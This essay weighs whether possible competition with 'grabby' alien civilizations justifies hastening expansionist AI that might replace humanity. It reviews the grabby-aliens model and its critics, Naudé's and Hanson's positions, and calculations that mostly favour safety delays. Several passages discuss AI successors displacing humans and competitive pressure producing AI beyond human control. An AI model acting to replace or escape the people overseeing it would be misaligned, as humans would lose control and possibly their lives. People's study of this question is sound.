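# Does possible competition with grabby aliens justify building expansionist AI successors?

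## The grabby aliens model and the doubts about it

Grabby aliens are hypothetical civilizations that expand through space steadily and at high speed, visibly change the regions they hold, and keep other civilizations from arising there. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and a statistical model. According to the model, such civilizations already hold close to half of the universe, and our descendants will meet one within a few billion years if they spread out too. Some writers conclude from this that humanity should build AI able to settle other star systems before other civilizations claim the space, and perhaps let that AI take humanity's place. Their argument raises questions about ethics and AI, but it starts from a claim about the universe that needs examining first.

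No one has ever observed an alien civilization. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, and the question remains puzzling because even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in something like 100 million years, about a hundredth of its age. One answer is that aliens exist but are quiet, meaning that they do not expand far, do not last long, or leave no visible mark. Astronomers could overlook any number of quiet civilizations, but grabby ones would be much harder to miss. This makes grabby civilizations easier to study from a distance, because an empty-looking sky is already some evidence about where they can be and how they move.

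### Hard steps and the power of time

The model builds on an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Life on a planet has to pass through a series of stages before it can produce intelligent observers. These might include the first living cell, photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and a species that builds things. Some stages may be easy, but Carter focused on the hard steps, which are so unlikely that the expected wait for each is far longer than the planet stays habitable, so most planets never get through them.

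If a hard step takes an average time *a*, and a planet stays habitable for a much shorter time *T*, the chance that the step happens in time is about *T/a*. A step that takes 100 billion years on average has about a 5% chance of happening on a planet that is habitable for 5 billion years. If a second step, with average waiting time *b*, has to come after the first, multiplying the two chances gives *T*²/*ab*, which must be halved because the events would fall in the wrong order half the time. For *n* hard steps, the chance is about *T*ⁿ divided by *n*! and by the product of all the waiting times. Nobody knows the waiting times, but they affect only the constant, so the chance grows as *T*ⁿ whatever they are. Doubling the habitable time doubles the chance if there is one hard step and multiplies it by 64 if there are six. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since the 1950s, because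 a cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to turn malignant.

The derivation also offers a way to estimate *n*. On the rare planets that complete all the hard steps in time, each step takes about *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, regardless of its difficulty, and about the same amount of time remains after the last step. Earth's habitable window is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable, which fits about 12 hard steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which fits about 4. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible. They then apply the power law to galaxy-sized regions, whose mix of stars changes over time. The law is a rougher approximation there, and by their own tests it fits worst if humanity is among the very first civilizations.

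### Humanity's early date

If the chance of advanced life rises as a steep power of time, humanity has appeared unusually early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old. With *n* = 6 and no other civilizations setting a deadline, the chance that a given region has produced advanced life by the age of 20 billion years is (20/13.8)⁶, or about nine, times the chance by now. For every civilization that has appeared so far, roughly eight more would appear in the next six billion years. The count could continue well past 20 billion years, since about 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some of them lasting two thousand times as long. If planets can stay habitable for a trillion years or more, six hard steps imply that over 99% of advanced life has yet to appear. Even if planets stay habitable for at most 10 billion years, humanity would be among the earliest 11% or so.

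One possibility is that the planets of small, long-lived stars (red dwarfs) are barren. These planets are subject to stellar flares, loss of atmosphere, and tidal locking, which keeps one side always facing the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems block Earth's route to advanced life but may not block other routes. Most would matter little on an ocean world, for instance.

The grabby aliens model explains humanity's early arrival by a deadline. If grabby civilizations arise in scattered places and soon spread to fill all of space, no new civilization can arise after that. The trillions of habitable years still to come are then irrelevant to how early we are, and any civilization that sees an empty sky must have arisen before space filled up. Among such civilizations, an arrival date of 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang is not strange. In a simulation of the model with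 *n* = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, half of all grabby civilizations originate between about 15 and 21 billion years after the Big Bang. That still makes humanity a little early, but not absurdly so.

### Why the sky looks empty, and what the model predicts

If grabby civilizations hold so much space, their territories should look enormous from Earth, most of them far wider than the full moon, but telescopes show nothing like this. The model's explanation is that these civilizations expand almost as fast as their light travels. Suppose one starts a billion light-years away, and ignore the stretching of space. Its light reaches us after a billion years. If its frontier moves at half the speed of light, it arrives a billion years after that. At 90% of lightspeed the gap shrinks to about 110 million years, and at 99% to 10 million. In most of the places from which such aliens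 could be seen, they have already arrived, and no native astronomers will evolve there. *Once we can see them, it's too late*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, describes the result as a tiny window in which a search could succeed. We should therefore expect an empty sky if expansion is fast, and Hanson and colleagues infer a speed of more than half that of light.

The model has three free parameters, each estimated from a single kind of evidence. The power *n* comes from Earth's history, and the expansion speed comes from the fact that we see no grabby civilizations in the sky. If humanity is equally likely to hold any rank among the origin dates of grabby civilizations, today's date gives the timescale of the power law, and hence how common these civilizations are. The fitted model implies that grabby civilizations now hold 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, that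 each will eventually control between roughly 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

The last figure, called here the meeting time, matters most for any argument about haste. It is the time from the start of our own expansion until our descendants first meet a grabby civilization. The paper gives exact values for two scenarios.

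| Scenario | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of light, *n* = 6 | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Three quarters of the speed of light, *n* = 12 | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

In the slower scenario, there is a 1% chance of a meeting within 19 million years. The difference between the rows comes mostly from *n*, the number of hard steps. Halving the speed of expansion halves the distances between civilizations but doesn't change the pattern of their origin dates, so the meeting time depends mainly on *n* and on the assumption that our own date is typical. Speed does strongly affect how many galaxies each civilization gets, because that number is proportional to the cube of the speed.

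The authors also draw a conclusion about quiet civilizations, on the assumption that grabby ones grow out of them. With *n* = 6, there would have to be more than ten thousand quiet civilizations for each grabby one before anyone should expect even one other civilization to have existed in the Milky Way's past. People who give humanity a fair chance of spreading to the stars should then expect the galaxy to have been empty so far. (The authors leave open whether spreading would be a good thing.)

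### Were there any hard steps?

In 2021 Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had occurred, but Mills, Macalady and colleagues published one in 2024, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Carter had noticed that humans arrived late in Earth's habitable life, and could think of no reason why evolution should have taken so long if it was quick by nature. Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that it had to wait for oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the air has reliably contained that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need far less, but even they had to wait through roughly the first half of Earth's history. On this view, each stage arrived once conditions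 on Earth allowed it, so our lateness is not evidence of luck.

Believers in hard steps also point out that the great innovations seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first lineage to make an innovation may have taken the available niche and shut out any repeats, or there may have been repeats whose evidence has been lost. Their best example is an amoeba called *Paulinella*, which acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria around 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of algae and plants. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would suspect that such structures had been acquired from bacteria twice.

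Mills and colleagues do not claim to have falsified hard steps, and they grant that the five usual candidates fall at fairly even intervals, as Carter's mathematics requires. The grabby aliens model can also accommodate a long wait for oxygen. A fixed delay shortens the time available for hard steps but leaves a power law in place, with a smaller *n*. If the oxygenation of a planet's air was itself unlikely, it would count as a geological hard step. The model has a more serious problem if *n* falls to 1 or 2 and planets do not last much longer than Earth, because humanity would then hardly be early and a deadline would have nothing to explain.

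That would remove the argument for grabby civilizations without making aliens any rarer. If Mills and colleagues are right, something like humanity should evolve fairly often on old Earth-like planets, and the absence of any sign of aliens needs another explanation. Their proposal is testable because it predicts that telescopes will find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many sufficiently old Earth-like planets. Such atmospheres would be rare if there were several hard steps.

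### Is our date a typical one?

An obvious objection to using today's date is that humanity is not grabby and may never be. Hanson and colleagues reply with an analogy in which a traveller on a strange planet judges, from the way things bounce, that a person could jump about 1.3 metres there, compared with 0.5 on Earth. That is evidence of weak gravity even if the traveller never jumps. Similarly, the date at which humanity might become grabby is a data point even if it never does. This answers the objection, but the model relies on one planet, which is less evidence than the traveller gets from watching many things bounce.

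Friederich and Wenmackers (2023), in *The future of intelligence in the Universe*, object to the inference itself. They compare it to the Doomsday argument, which infers from our early place among all the humans who might ever live that there will not be many more of them. Both arguments depend on unusual background knowledge. For the grabby aliens argument, one has to estimate the prior probability of a grabby future while knowing which stars will have habitable planets, and for how long, but not knowing one's own date, and nobody has ever been in that position. Friederich and Wenmackers suspect that this probability is very low, because many things have to be true together: the civilizations must be fast, lasting, visible and hostile to newcomers, and must arise according to a power law.

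This last point is weaker than it looks, because the model requires only about one civilization with those properties in every million galaxies. An obstacle that is difficult but possible to overcome would only make grabby civilizations rarer, as Friederich and Wenmackers acknowledge. To rule them out, the obstacle would have to be one that nobody can ever overcome, such as a physical barrier to travel between galaxies. The objection about background knowledge is harder to answer, and a reconstruction of the model by the researcher Tristan Cook shows how much depends on it.

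Cook ran the calculation under rival rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people reason as if they were a random draw from all possible observers, which favours hypotheses with more observers in our situation. Using this rule, Cook finds it almost certain that there are many grabby civilizations in the part of the universe our descendants could affect. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people reason as if they were a random draw from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, which favours hypotheses that make us typical. Hanson and colleagues tacitly rely on this second rule, but Cook applied it and got the opposite result, with about 85% confidence that there are no grabby civilizations in our future.

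The reason is again red dwarfs. In Cook's calculation, the hypothesis that their long-lived planets are barren explains our early date better than a deadline does. Hanson (2022), in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, replies that Cook's starting assumptions nearly guarantee this result. They set the median for the longest habitable lifetime of a planet at about 10 billion years, although the median planet lasts 5,000 billion, and the median number of hard steps at 0, 1 or 3. Cook also tried a much wider range of lifetimes, and the calculation still favored short ones. But Hanson notes that 60% of the weight in that run was on cases with less than one grabby civilization per observable universe, which is too few to set a deadline. Their positions are closer than they seem, since Cook also found that anyone certain that red dwarf planets can support advanced life should expect grabby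 civilizations, even under self-sampling. Astronomers can make progress on whether those planets can support such life, but not on the choice between the two rules, which philosophers have debated for decades.

### Why are we not grabby ourselves?

Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, uses self-sampling to argue against the model. If grabby civilizations will fill the universe and stay there, nearly all the observers who ever live will belong to one. A random observer should therefore expect to be in a grabby civilization, but we are not. By the same reasoning, this is as puzzling as the fact that we don't live beside a red dwarf.

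The simplest way around the problem is to count only civilizations that arose independently, as Hanson and colleagues in effect do. Barta asks what justifies choosing that group. One could equally well count only observers who arose around yellow suns, which would make humanity trivially typical and leave no puzzle about its earliness. Another way is to suppose that an expansion contains hardly any observers, because it consists of automated probes and engineering works with nobody aboard, or of machines that do everything a civilization does without being conscious. Barta finds these ideas unappealing but not impossible.

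The restriction to independent origins is less arbitrary than Barta suggests, because the model is about when civilizations begin, and someone born into a civilization that already spans a million galaxies adds no separate beginning to the data. But it is still a choice, and the prediction depends on it. Self-indication avoids the paradox entirely because it counts only observers in our own situation. However, anyone who adopts it also gives up the argument from earliness, and their reason for believing in grabby civilizations has to be that worlds where life arises more easily contain more observers like us.

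### Expansion that nobody can see

The estimate of speed assumes that expanding civilizations are conspicuous. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that they probably would not be. Once a civilization has industry in space that AI can run and repair, it no longer needs to send anyone anywhere and can instead send small probes that observe, store archives and build a few more probes from local material. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of lightspeed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which is very little energy for such a civilization. It could fill its reachable neighbourhood with probes in about 10 million years without dimming any stars. Friederich and Wenmackers add a motive for staying inconspicuous, since a civilization that visibly transforms its surroundings draws stronger rivals' attention to them.

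Ivliev argues that quiet probes would require so few resources that even one old civilization within range should have left some near the Sun. Nobody has found any, and Ivliev takes this as a sign that no such civilization arose in the part of the Galaxy from which it could have reached us. This inference depends on how thorough the search has been, and a dormant 10-kilogram object somewhere in the solar system would be very easy to miss.

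Hanson and colleagues considered the possibility that grabby aliens change the space they occupy too subtly for astronomers to have noticed. This alone would do limited damage to their model. The empty sky would no longer be evidence of how fast civilizations expand, and each civilization might end up with far fewer galaxies, but the meeting times would change little. The problem is more serious if civilizations that expand discreetly also leave room for others, as Friederich and Wenmackers think they might. New civilizations would then have no deadline and could keep arising inside occupied space for as long as there are habitable planets. Our early date would need another explanation, and barren red dwarfs are the obvious candidate.

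## The argument for AI successors, and who makes it

Suppose the model survives these doubts and grabby civilizations really are on their way. The argument for building expansionist AI then needs five premises:

1. Other civilizations will take whatever humanity leaves unclaimed.
2. Only AI can expand fast enough to compete with them.
3. Waiting would cost us much of what we could have reached.
4. It would be worse for aliens to hold those resources than for us or our AI to hold them.
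5. The gain is large enough to outweigh the danger that AI poses to humanity, or even to permit AI to replace humanity.

The fifth premise has two endings because the argument can be for either expansion-capable AI or an AI successor. Expansion-capable AI can settle other star systems and use their resources, whether or not it acts for humans. An AI successor takes over Earth's future from humanity, leaving humans sidelined or gone. Someone could accept the first four premises and want expansion-capable AI, but oppose letting any AI replace humanity. Nobody discussed below defends all five premises, but several people defend some of them.

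### Claiming space or surviving a meeting

People who worry about grabby aliens have two motives. The resource argument is that distant galaxies are valuable and we should claim them before others do. On this view, delay loses us galaxies even if the aliens are friendly. The defence argument is that the aliens may be dangerous and we need to be strong enough to survive meeting them. *Aliens and intergalactic spheres of influence* (2021), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, raised the idea of defence before the final version of the grabby aliens model came out. It asked readers whether humanity should become grabby "as a defensive precaution" or stay quiet and hope for the best.

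The resource version is compatible with an AI successor that wipes out humanity, as long as the successor claims galaxies and puts them to good use. The defence version is much harder to reconcile with such a successor, because the people who wanted protection would already be gone.

### Naudé's case for speeding up AI

The economist Naudé (2023) gives the clearest defence version of the argument in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, as a thought experiment that starts from a forecast of AI on Earth. In this forecast, today's narrow systems grow into artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches human abilities across the board. AGI then improves itself until it far exceeds us, and within about forty years a single system makes the highest-level decisions for the whole planet. Perhaps after millions of years, it spreads through the galaxy. If Earth is typical, the same should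 happen elsewhere, and some civilizations may be ahead of us by hundreds of millions of years. Any advanced aliens we meet will therefore probably be AI. This step extrapolates from a single planet, and from a future that planet has not yet reached.

Naudé gives two reasons why an alien AI would threaten us. The first is the dark forest idea, in which civilizations hide and destroy any others they discover because they cannot be sure of the others' intentions. The second is what Naudé calls the Galactic Colonization Imperative. Resources on any one planet run out and natural selection favours civilizations that spread, so an alien AI might want to take Earth before its inhabitants start expanding. Naudé also quotes Miller and Felton, who combine the resource and defence arguments by saying that a civilization that leaves its neighbourhood unsettled risks losing valuable resources to others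 and eventually being overcome by them.

Naudé recommends that humanity speed up AI, keep its economy growing fast enough to afford AI and space travel, and put more work into finding out why we see no signs of aliens. Naudé suggests that moving sooner to a "post-human, AGI led civilization" may, paradoxically, be a wise precaution, because we may need AI to detect hostile aliens and protect ourselves from them. Holding AI back could therefore eventually prove fatal.

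A footnote makes the case by comparing humanity's odds with and without AGI. Without AGI, an alien AI may eventually wipe out humanity, if nothing else kills us first. With AGI, we have at least a small chance of survival. To make the comparison explicit, let *r* be the chance that our own AI destroys us, and *s* the chance that, if it doesn't, it later gets us safely through a meeting with aliens. Building AGI then gives humanity a (1 − *r*) × *s* chance of surviving both. If the chance without AGI is zero, even a tiny *s* is an improvement.

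But this compares building AGI with never building it, and doesn't address how fast to build it. If *s* is 50%, and *r* is 10% for a careful programme and 20% for a rushed one, the careful programme gives humanity a 45% chance and the rushed one 40%. Rushing helps only if the careful programme would finish too late for the meeting with grabby aliens, which Naudé, following Hanson, expects in around 500 million years.

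It is also unclear who is supposed to survive. The footnote is about humanity, but a post-human civilization might have no humans in it. Naudé also writes that we need an aligned superintelligence, one whose goals fit ours, to detect alien AI and protect us, but acknowledges at the start of the paper that nobody knows how to build one. The case for protection therefore supports AI that keeps humans safe, but not AI that replaces them.

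Naudé acknowledges other weaknesses. Humans evolved to fear rivals, but AI has a different history and might prefer to cooperate with other civilizations or avoid them. Very advanced aliens might also explore by remote sensing and make whatever they want at home, which would leave them no reason to conquer anyone. Naudé concedes at the end of the paper that its two starting hypotheses, that AGI is possible and that aliens exist, may be wrong. He also advises humanity to keep radio silence and avoid looking like a fast-expanding civilization, since that could provoke an attack. This advice seems hard to follow while settling the galaxy.

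### What Hanson says about expansion

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, would be the natural person to make the resource version of the argument, because he led the work on grabby aliens and has long argued that AIs will be our descendants. But his statements about expansion fall well short of claiming that we have a duty to build successors.

In the 2021 paper, Hanson and colleagues say it is possible, and "perhaps even desirable", that our descendants will not become grabby. They add that we might at least like to have the option, since in many of the futures where humanity stays small, the cause is extinction or a permanent limit rather than choice.

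Hanson is keener on expansion in the post *Non-Grabby Legacies* (2021). He argues that our descendants will affect the universe far more if they become grabby, so most of their expected influence lies in that scenario, even if it is unlikely. He also considers what we could leave behind if they don't. Grabby aliens should arrive in about a billion years, probably without having met another grabby civilization, so they will be eager to learn what others are like and will study any quiet civilization they find. We could leave them records on the Moon or Mars, where objects last longer than on Earth's surface, or send signals timed to reach them. Hanson suggests that readers who find this legacy unexciting should work on becoming grabby. This argument appeals to ambition and does not imply that alien control of the galaxies would be bad, which premise 4 requires.

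Hanson connected AI to expansion in an April 2023 interview with Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency and AI. A recent open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Hanson opposed a pause even if governments could enforce it worldwide, because getting the reassurance people wanted would take at least decades. He thinks that elites around the world increasingly agree on what to forbid, and that they have already held back nuclear power and human genetic engineering. His deeper worry is that if this continues for thousands of years, they may also forbid the first interstellar colony, since colonists would be beyond their control and might one day return to challenge them. He sees banning AI as one of many steps towards becoming a quiet civilization.

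One of the hosts then argued much more bluntly that it takes only one grabby tribe to dominate the rest, so choosing not to grab means choosing to be grabbed. Hanson answered that in a society with laws, the risk that somebody else might steal something is no reason to steal it first, and that sufficiently powerful aliens could agree on laws against grabbing. He doubts that they have, because most of space looks empty and nobody is guarding it, so "you either grab it or somebody else does."

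This is premise 1 in Hanson's own words. In the same conversation, however, Hanson acknowledged that expansion would bring conflict and possibly war, the loss of the natural universe, and descendants we would find alien. Hanson also thought that grabby civilizations might make peace where they met, and would want to preserve the few quiet ones they came across as evidence about other aliens. This is limited comfort, since they might still freeze-dry us and run experiments, but it gives humanity some chance of surviving a meeting without AI of its own, a possibility Naudé's footnote leaves out.

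Hanson is wary of military preparation too. In *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022), he describes young grabby civilizations that fear neighbours they have never seen. Each taxes its interior heavily and ships resources towards its future borders. If two equally prepared civilizations then meet, most of that effort may have been wasted when it could have supported peaceful lives.

About ten years after his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson gave an interview to Info-Tech Research Group, titled *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*. In it, he wants humanity to grow in capability, wisdom and "spatial extent", and he worries most about a stable world system that blocks expansion. But he is "not that eager for faster change" and cares more about making growth reliable. The title goes further than Hanson does, since he says it would be "pretty bad" if AI killed off humans.

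### AIs as descendants

Hanson's case for accepting AI as our heir relies on a broad definition of "descendant". Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defines it as a future thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it to. This includes children and people who inherit a culture, and would also include AIs that we train on human writing and teach to value music, friendship or law. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson concludes that AIs are "literally our descendants" and that our instinct to fear them as strange rivals is a mistake, since evolution made creatures suspicious of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards their own offspring.

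The article compares AIs to people who might someday live in space. It would be odd to forbid anyone to leave Earth on the grounds that space is bigger and its inhabitants will eventually dominate, since those inhabitants would also be our descendants. The comparison counters a general prejudice against unfamiliar minds. It does little to answer the fear that a particular AI would kill people, because the same fear about a particular space colonist would be just as good a reason to stop that colonist.

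On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) disputes the claim that AIs are literally our descendants. Hanson can define "descendant" broadly, but the definition then covers strange cases. If aliens found our records on the Moon and took up some of our habits, they would arguably become our descendants to a small degree. Few people would think this settled whether the aliens should have our galaxy. How much we should welcome an heir depends on what it inherits and what it does, and we can't tell either from the word "descendant".

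This argument doesn't need grabby aliens either. In The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, part of an interview series on what would make a worthy successor to humanity, Hanson worries that our civilization is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive one will replace it. In autumn 2026 Hanson was still writing about AIs and aliens, in separate posts titled *Don't Other AIs* and *Why Might Aliens Visit Earth?* (Hanson, 2026). Hanson has thus argued that unclaimed space will go to others and that AIs can be legitimate heirs, but does not claim in any of these works that the first point obliges us to build the heirs.

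### Why machines would do the travelling

Premise 2 is the easiest of the five to defend. Each kilogram carries about 3.9 terawatt-hours of kinetic energy at half the speed of light, the model's lower bound for grabby expansion. Even with perfect engines, launching a 10-kilogram probe at that speed would take about half a day of the world's present electricity output. Launching a 10,000-tonne ship with people, food, air and shielding would take about 1,300 years of that output. Both would also have to slow down on arrival.

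Distance is a bigger obstacle than weight. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so the trip would take 5 million years at half lightspeed. Relativity would shorten this to about 4.3 million years for anyone on board, which is still far too long for a human crew. A machine could shut down for most of the journey. In *An Alien War Nightmare*, Hanson explains that a civilization could expand this fast by devoting large resources to accelerating tiny seeds, which grow exponentially from local material once they arrive.

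Many space enthusiasts have accepted that machines will go to the stars first. *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (Centauri Dreams, 2025) predicts fully autonomous starships carrying machine minds, and calls for those minds to be as close to human as possible. *The elephant at Starbase* (Mindplex) predicts that our AI "mind children" will expand into interstellar space "on our behalf and in our stead".

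Those last two phrases describe different arrangements, and one can exist without the other. A lawyer acts on behalf of a client who still exists and has their own interests. Similarly, probes could settle other galaxies on behalf of humans who still live around the Sun. The probes might even carry humans as information, either as genomes for growing people on arrival or as computer emulations of human brains like those in *The Age of Em*. Nobody knows how to do either yet. But the physics only requires the travellers to be small and durable, and doesn't determine who benefits from the trip or who governs Earth.

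Nobody on Earth could supervise a probe in Andromeda, because a message would take 2.5 million years to get there. The probe's makers would have to give it goals that stayed intact through many generations of copying. But human colonists would be just as hard to control at that distance, and an AI can be independent in Andromeda without being in charge of Earth.

### Would competition remove the humans?

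Competition might not let such an arrangement last. An AI that has to wait for human approval, or set resources aside for human use, could lose to one that does neither. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist interviewed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expects this pressure to start on Earth. He thinks that once machines are more productive than people, investors will ask why they should fund education and other human institutions when fully automated ones pay better. Hanson described the same kind of selection on a cosmic scale to Bankless, saying that most civilizations may prefer to stay at home, but the few that spread will come to dominate the universe. If probes without human limits spread even slightly faster than others, they could end up controlling most of the distant frontier.

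This is a good reason to doubt that human control would last across galaxies. It is a weaker reason to expect competition to eliminate humans, because leaving them alone would mean forgoing so little. At the low end of the model's range, a grabby civilization ends up with 100,000 galaxies. Hanson and colleagues put the average galaxy at about 100 million stars, which makes 10 trillion stars. A civilization that left the Sun to humanity would give up one ten-trillionth of its stars, and it is hard to imagine so small a loss deciding a contest. Long delays while humans deliberate, or strict rules about what probes may do, could matter much more.

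The pressure to compete would also come from Earth long before it came from aliens, because our descendants can lose territory only to each other until they meet another grabby civilization. People on Earth could set rules for that contest before it begins, but they would need worldwide agreement and the power to enforce it. That is close to the world system that Hanson fears would end expansion. So keeping AI that is capable of expansion answerable to humans conflicts with leaving it free to expand as fast as possible.

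Even if uncontrolled AI would win, that would not be a reason to build it. Opponents of superintelligence use the same 2021 paper to argue the opposite. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying a book against building such AI, cites the paper to support the idea that other species capable of civilization may exist far from Earth. If they do, the damage from a rogue superintelligence would extend well beyond Earth, and humans could be the ones who build the dangerous alien AI that Naudé wants protection from.

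## What a delay would cost, and whether haste would protect us

If uncontrolled AI is dangerous, the obvious response is to take longer to build it. According to Premise 3, waiting would make us lose much of what we could have reached. We can check this with numbers from the grabby aliens model, though the estimate below is this reference's own.

Suppose we and a grabby neighbour expand at the same speed and stop where we meet. If we start *d* years late, our frontier will still be *d* years' travel short of the original meeting point when the aliens reach it. Each side then crosses half of that gap, so the border ends up closer to us by half its width.

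Let *T* be the time until we would first meet a neighbour without the delay. Our territory would have stretched *T* years' travel towards that neighbour, and the delay shortens this by *d*/2. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so for short delays the share of territory lost is about 3*d*/(2*T*). The true share is probably lower, because our borders with other neighbours lie farther out, where the same retreat removes a smaller fraction of our territory.

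| Delay | Share lost if *T* is 488 million years | Share lost if *T* is 19 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.8 parts per billion | 19 parts per billion |
| 100 years | 3 parts in 10 million | 8 parts in a million |
| 1 million years | 0.3% | 8% |

These two values of *T* are the 25th and 1st percentiles of the model's slower scenario.

The estimate assumes that a delay in building AI postpones expansion by the same amount, and that value grows in proportion to territory. If extra galaxies matter less once we have many, the loss is smaller still. The estimate also leaves out the expansion of the universe, which puts slightly more than one galaxy a year permanently out of our reach. But billions of galaxies remain reachable, and those we lose are so distant that grabby aliens would probably reach them first.

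If waiting raises the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, that gain justifies a delay of at least 3.3 million years when *T* is 488 million years. This minimum is for a rise from 99% to 100%. A rise from 50% to 51% is proportionally larger and justifies a delay of about 6.4 million years. If *T* is only 19 million years, a one-point gain still justifies at least 127,000 years. Even if *T* is 6 million years, the 1st percentile of the model's faster scenario, it justifies 40,000 years, which is several times longer than writing has existed.

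### Waiting for safety, and waiting for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison, without considering aliens, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He calculated that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies forgoes over ten trillion potential human lives, even if we count only biological people. He still concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of years or decades wastes a minute fraction of their potential, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Competition with grabby aliens cuts that to about 3 million, which makes each year of delay matter more but doesn't change the conclusion.

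The delays under discussion today are far shorter. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow AI development down but considers a stop or pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first (Amodei 2026). That race is against rivals on Earth, and a lead in it may last months. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes, among other measures, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

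Such a wait would not cause an equal delay. Lifland estimates that it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the delay to superintelligence at about four months, because research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use. A four-month delay would lose us about one part in a billion of our eventual territory, so the wait would be worth it if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than about one in a billion. Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China to achieve it. A thirty-year delay would lose us about 9 parts in 100 million. These losses are too small for competition with aliens to decide between Amodei's months and Lifland's years.

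Waiting could even gain us territory if we used the time to build faster probes. Sandberg (2018) finds in *Space races* that, for a destination a billion light-years away, an extra billionth of the speed of light makes up for about a year's wait. The same trade-off applies at a border with aliens. If *T* is 488 million years, we make up for a century's delay if it lets us expand faster by two parts in ten million. Waiting stops helping when technology reaches its limits, but nobody is near them yet.

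Sandberg also shows that setting off immediately for the farthest target can be a mistake. In one example, a group uses most of a solar system's resources to reach a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years if it went directly, but if it first spends some years collecting resources from nearby stars, it can launch much faster probes and arrive in 214 years. Collecting for fewer than 7 years is too little to win, and collecting for more than 40 gives the rival too much of a head start. The richer group could also have done the same. Haste may therefore still help in a race between groups from Earth in a way that it does not in the distant race with aliens.

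### Building later and never building

The best case for haste is that superintelligence might save the lives of people alive now, which has little to do with territory. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers these people's interests and deliberately leaves aliens out. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if it goes well, which is roughly their life expectancy if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then gives them a longer expected life than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

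That figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, so that safety research can reduce the danger first, waiting is often better than launching immediately. The best delay is usually at most a few years, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses slowly. He recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause before full deployment, when researchers can test the real system. His conclusions differ from those in his 2003 paper largely because the two analyses count different people's interests. The 2003 paper did note that those who care only about existing people should give more weight to speed, since existing people may die waiting.

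Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong, and two of them are serious for anyone who cares about the long-term future. A brief precautionary pause might become a permanent ban. The people in charge might keep postponing the launch, especially if they were healthy enough to expect many more years of life. Or another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, might strike while we waited for an AI that could have prevented it.

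Either the risk that a pause becomes permanent or the risk of another catastrophe during it could easily outweigh the benefit of waiting. Suppose a pause raises the chance that AI goes well from 80% to 85%, but has a 10% chance of becoming permanent. The overall chance of success falls to 76.5%, so the pause is a mistake. If the chance of permanence is only 2%, the overall chance rises to 83.3% and the pause is worthwhile. A one-in-a-million chance per year of a catastrophe that ends civilization adds over 300 times as much to the expected loss from waiting as grabby aliens do when *T* is 488 million years.

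These are good reasons to design a pause carefully. A developer that uses its lead over competitors for extra safety work can wait only until they catch up, so its pause ends by itself. A tightly enforced worldwide ban has no such limit, and Bostrom thinks it is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent. Amodei's waiting period would expire after 60 to 90 days, though a government agency could extend it substantially.

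Grabby aliens somewhat strengthen the case against a permanent ban on expansion-capable AI. If humanity never builds such AI, and cannot expand without it, other civilizations will eventually get everything we could have had. How bad that would be depends on what they do with it. But building the AI in 2150 instead of 2050 would lose us only about 3 parts in 10 million of what we could have had.

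### The dark forest

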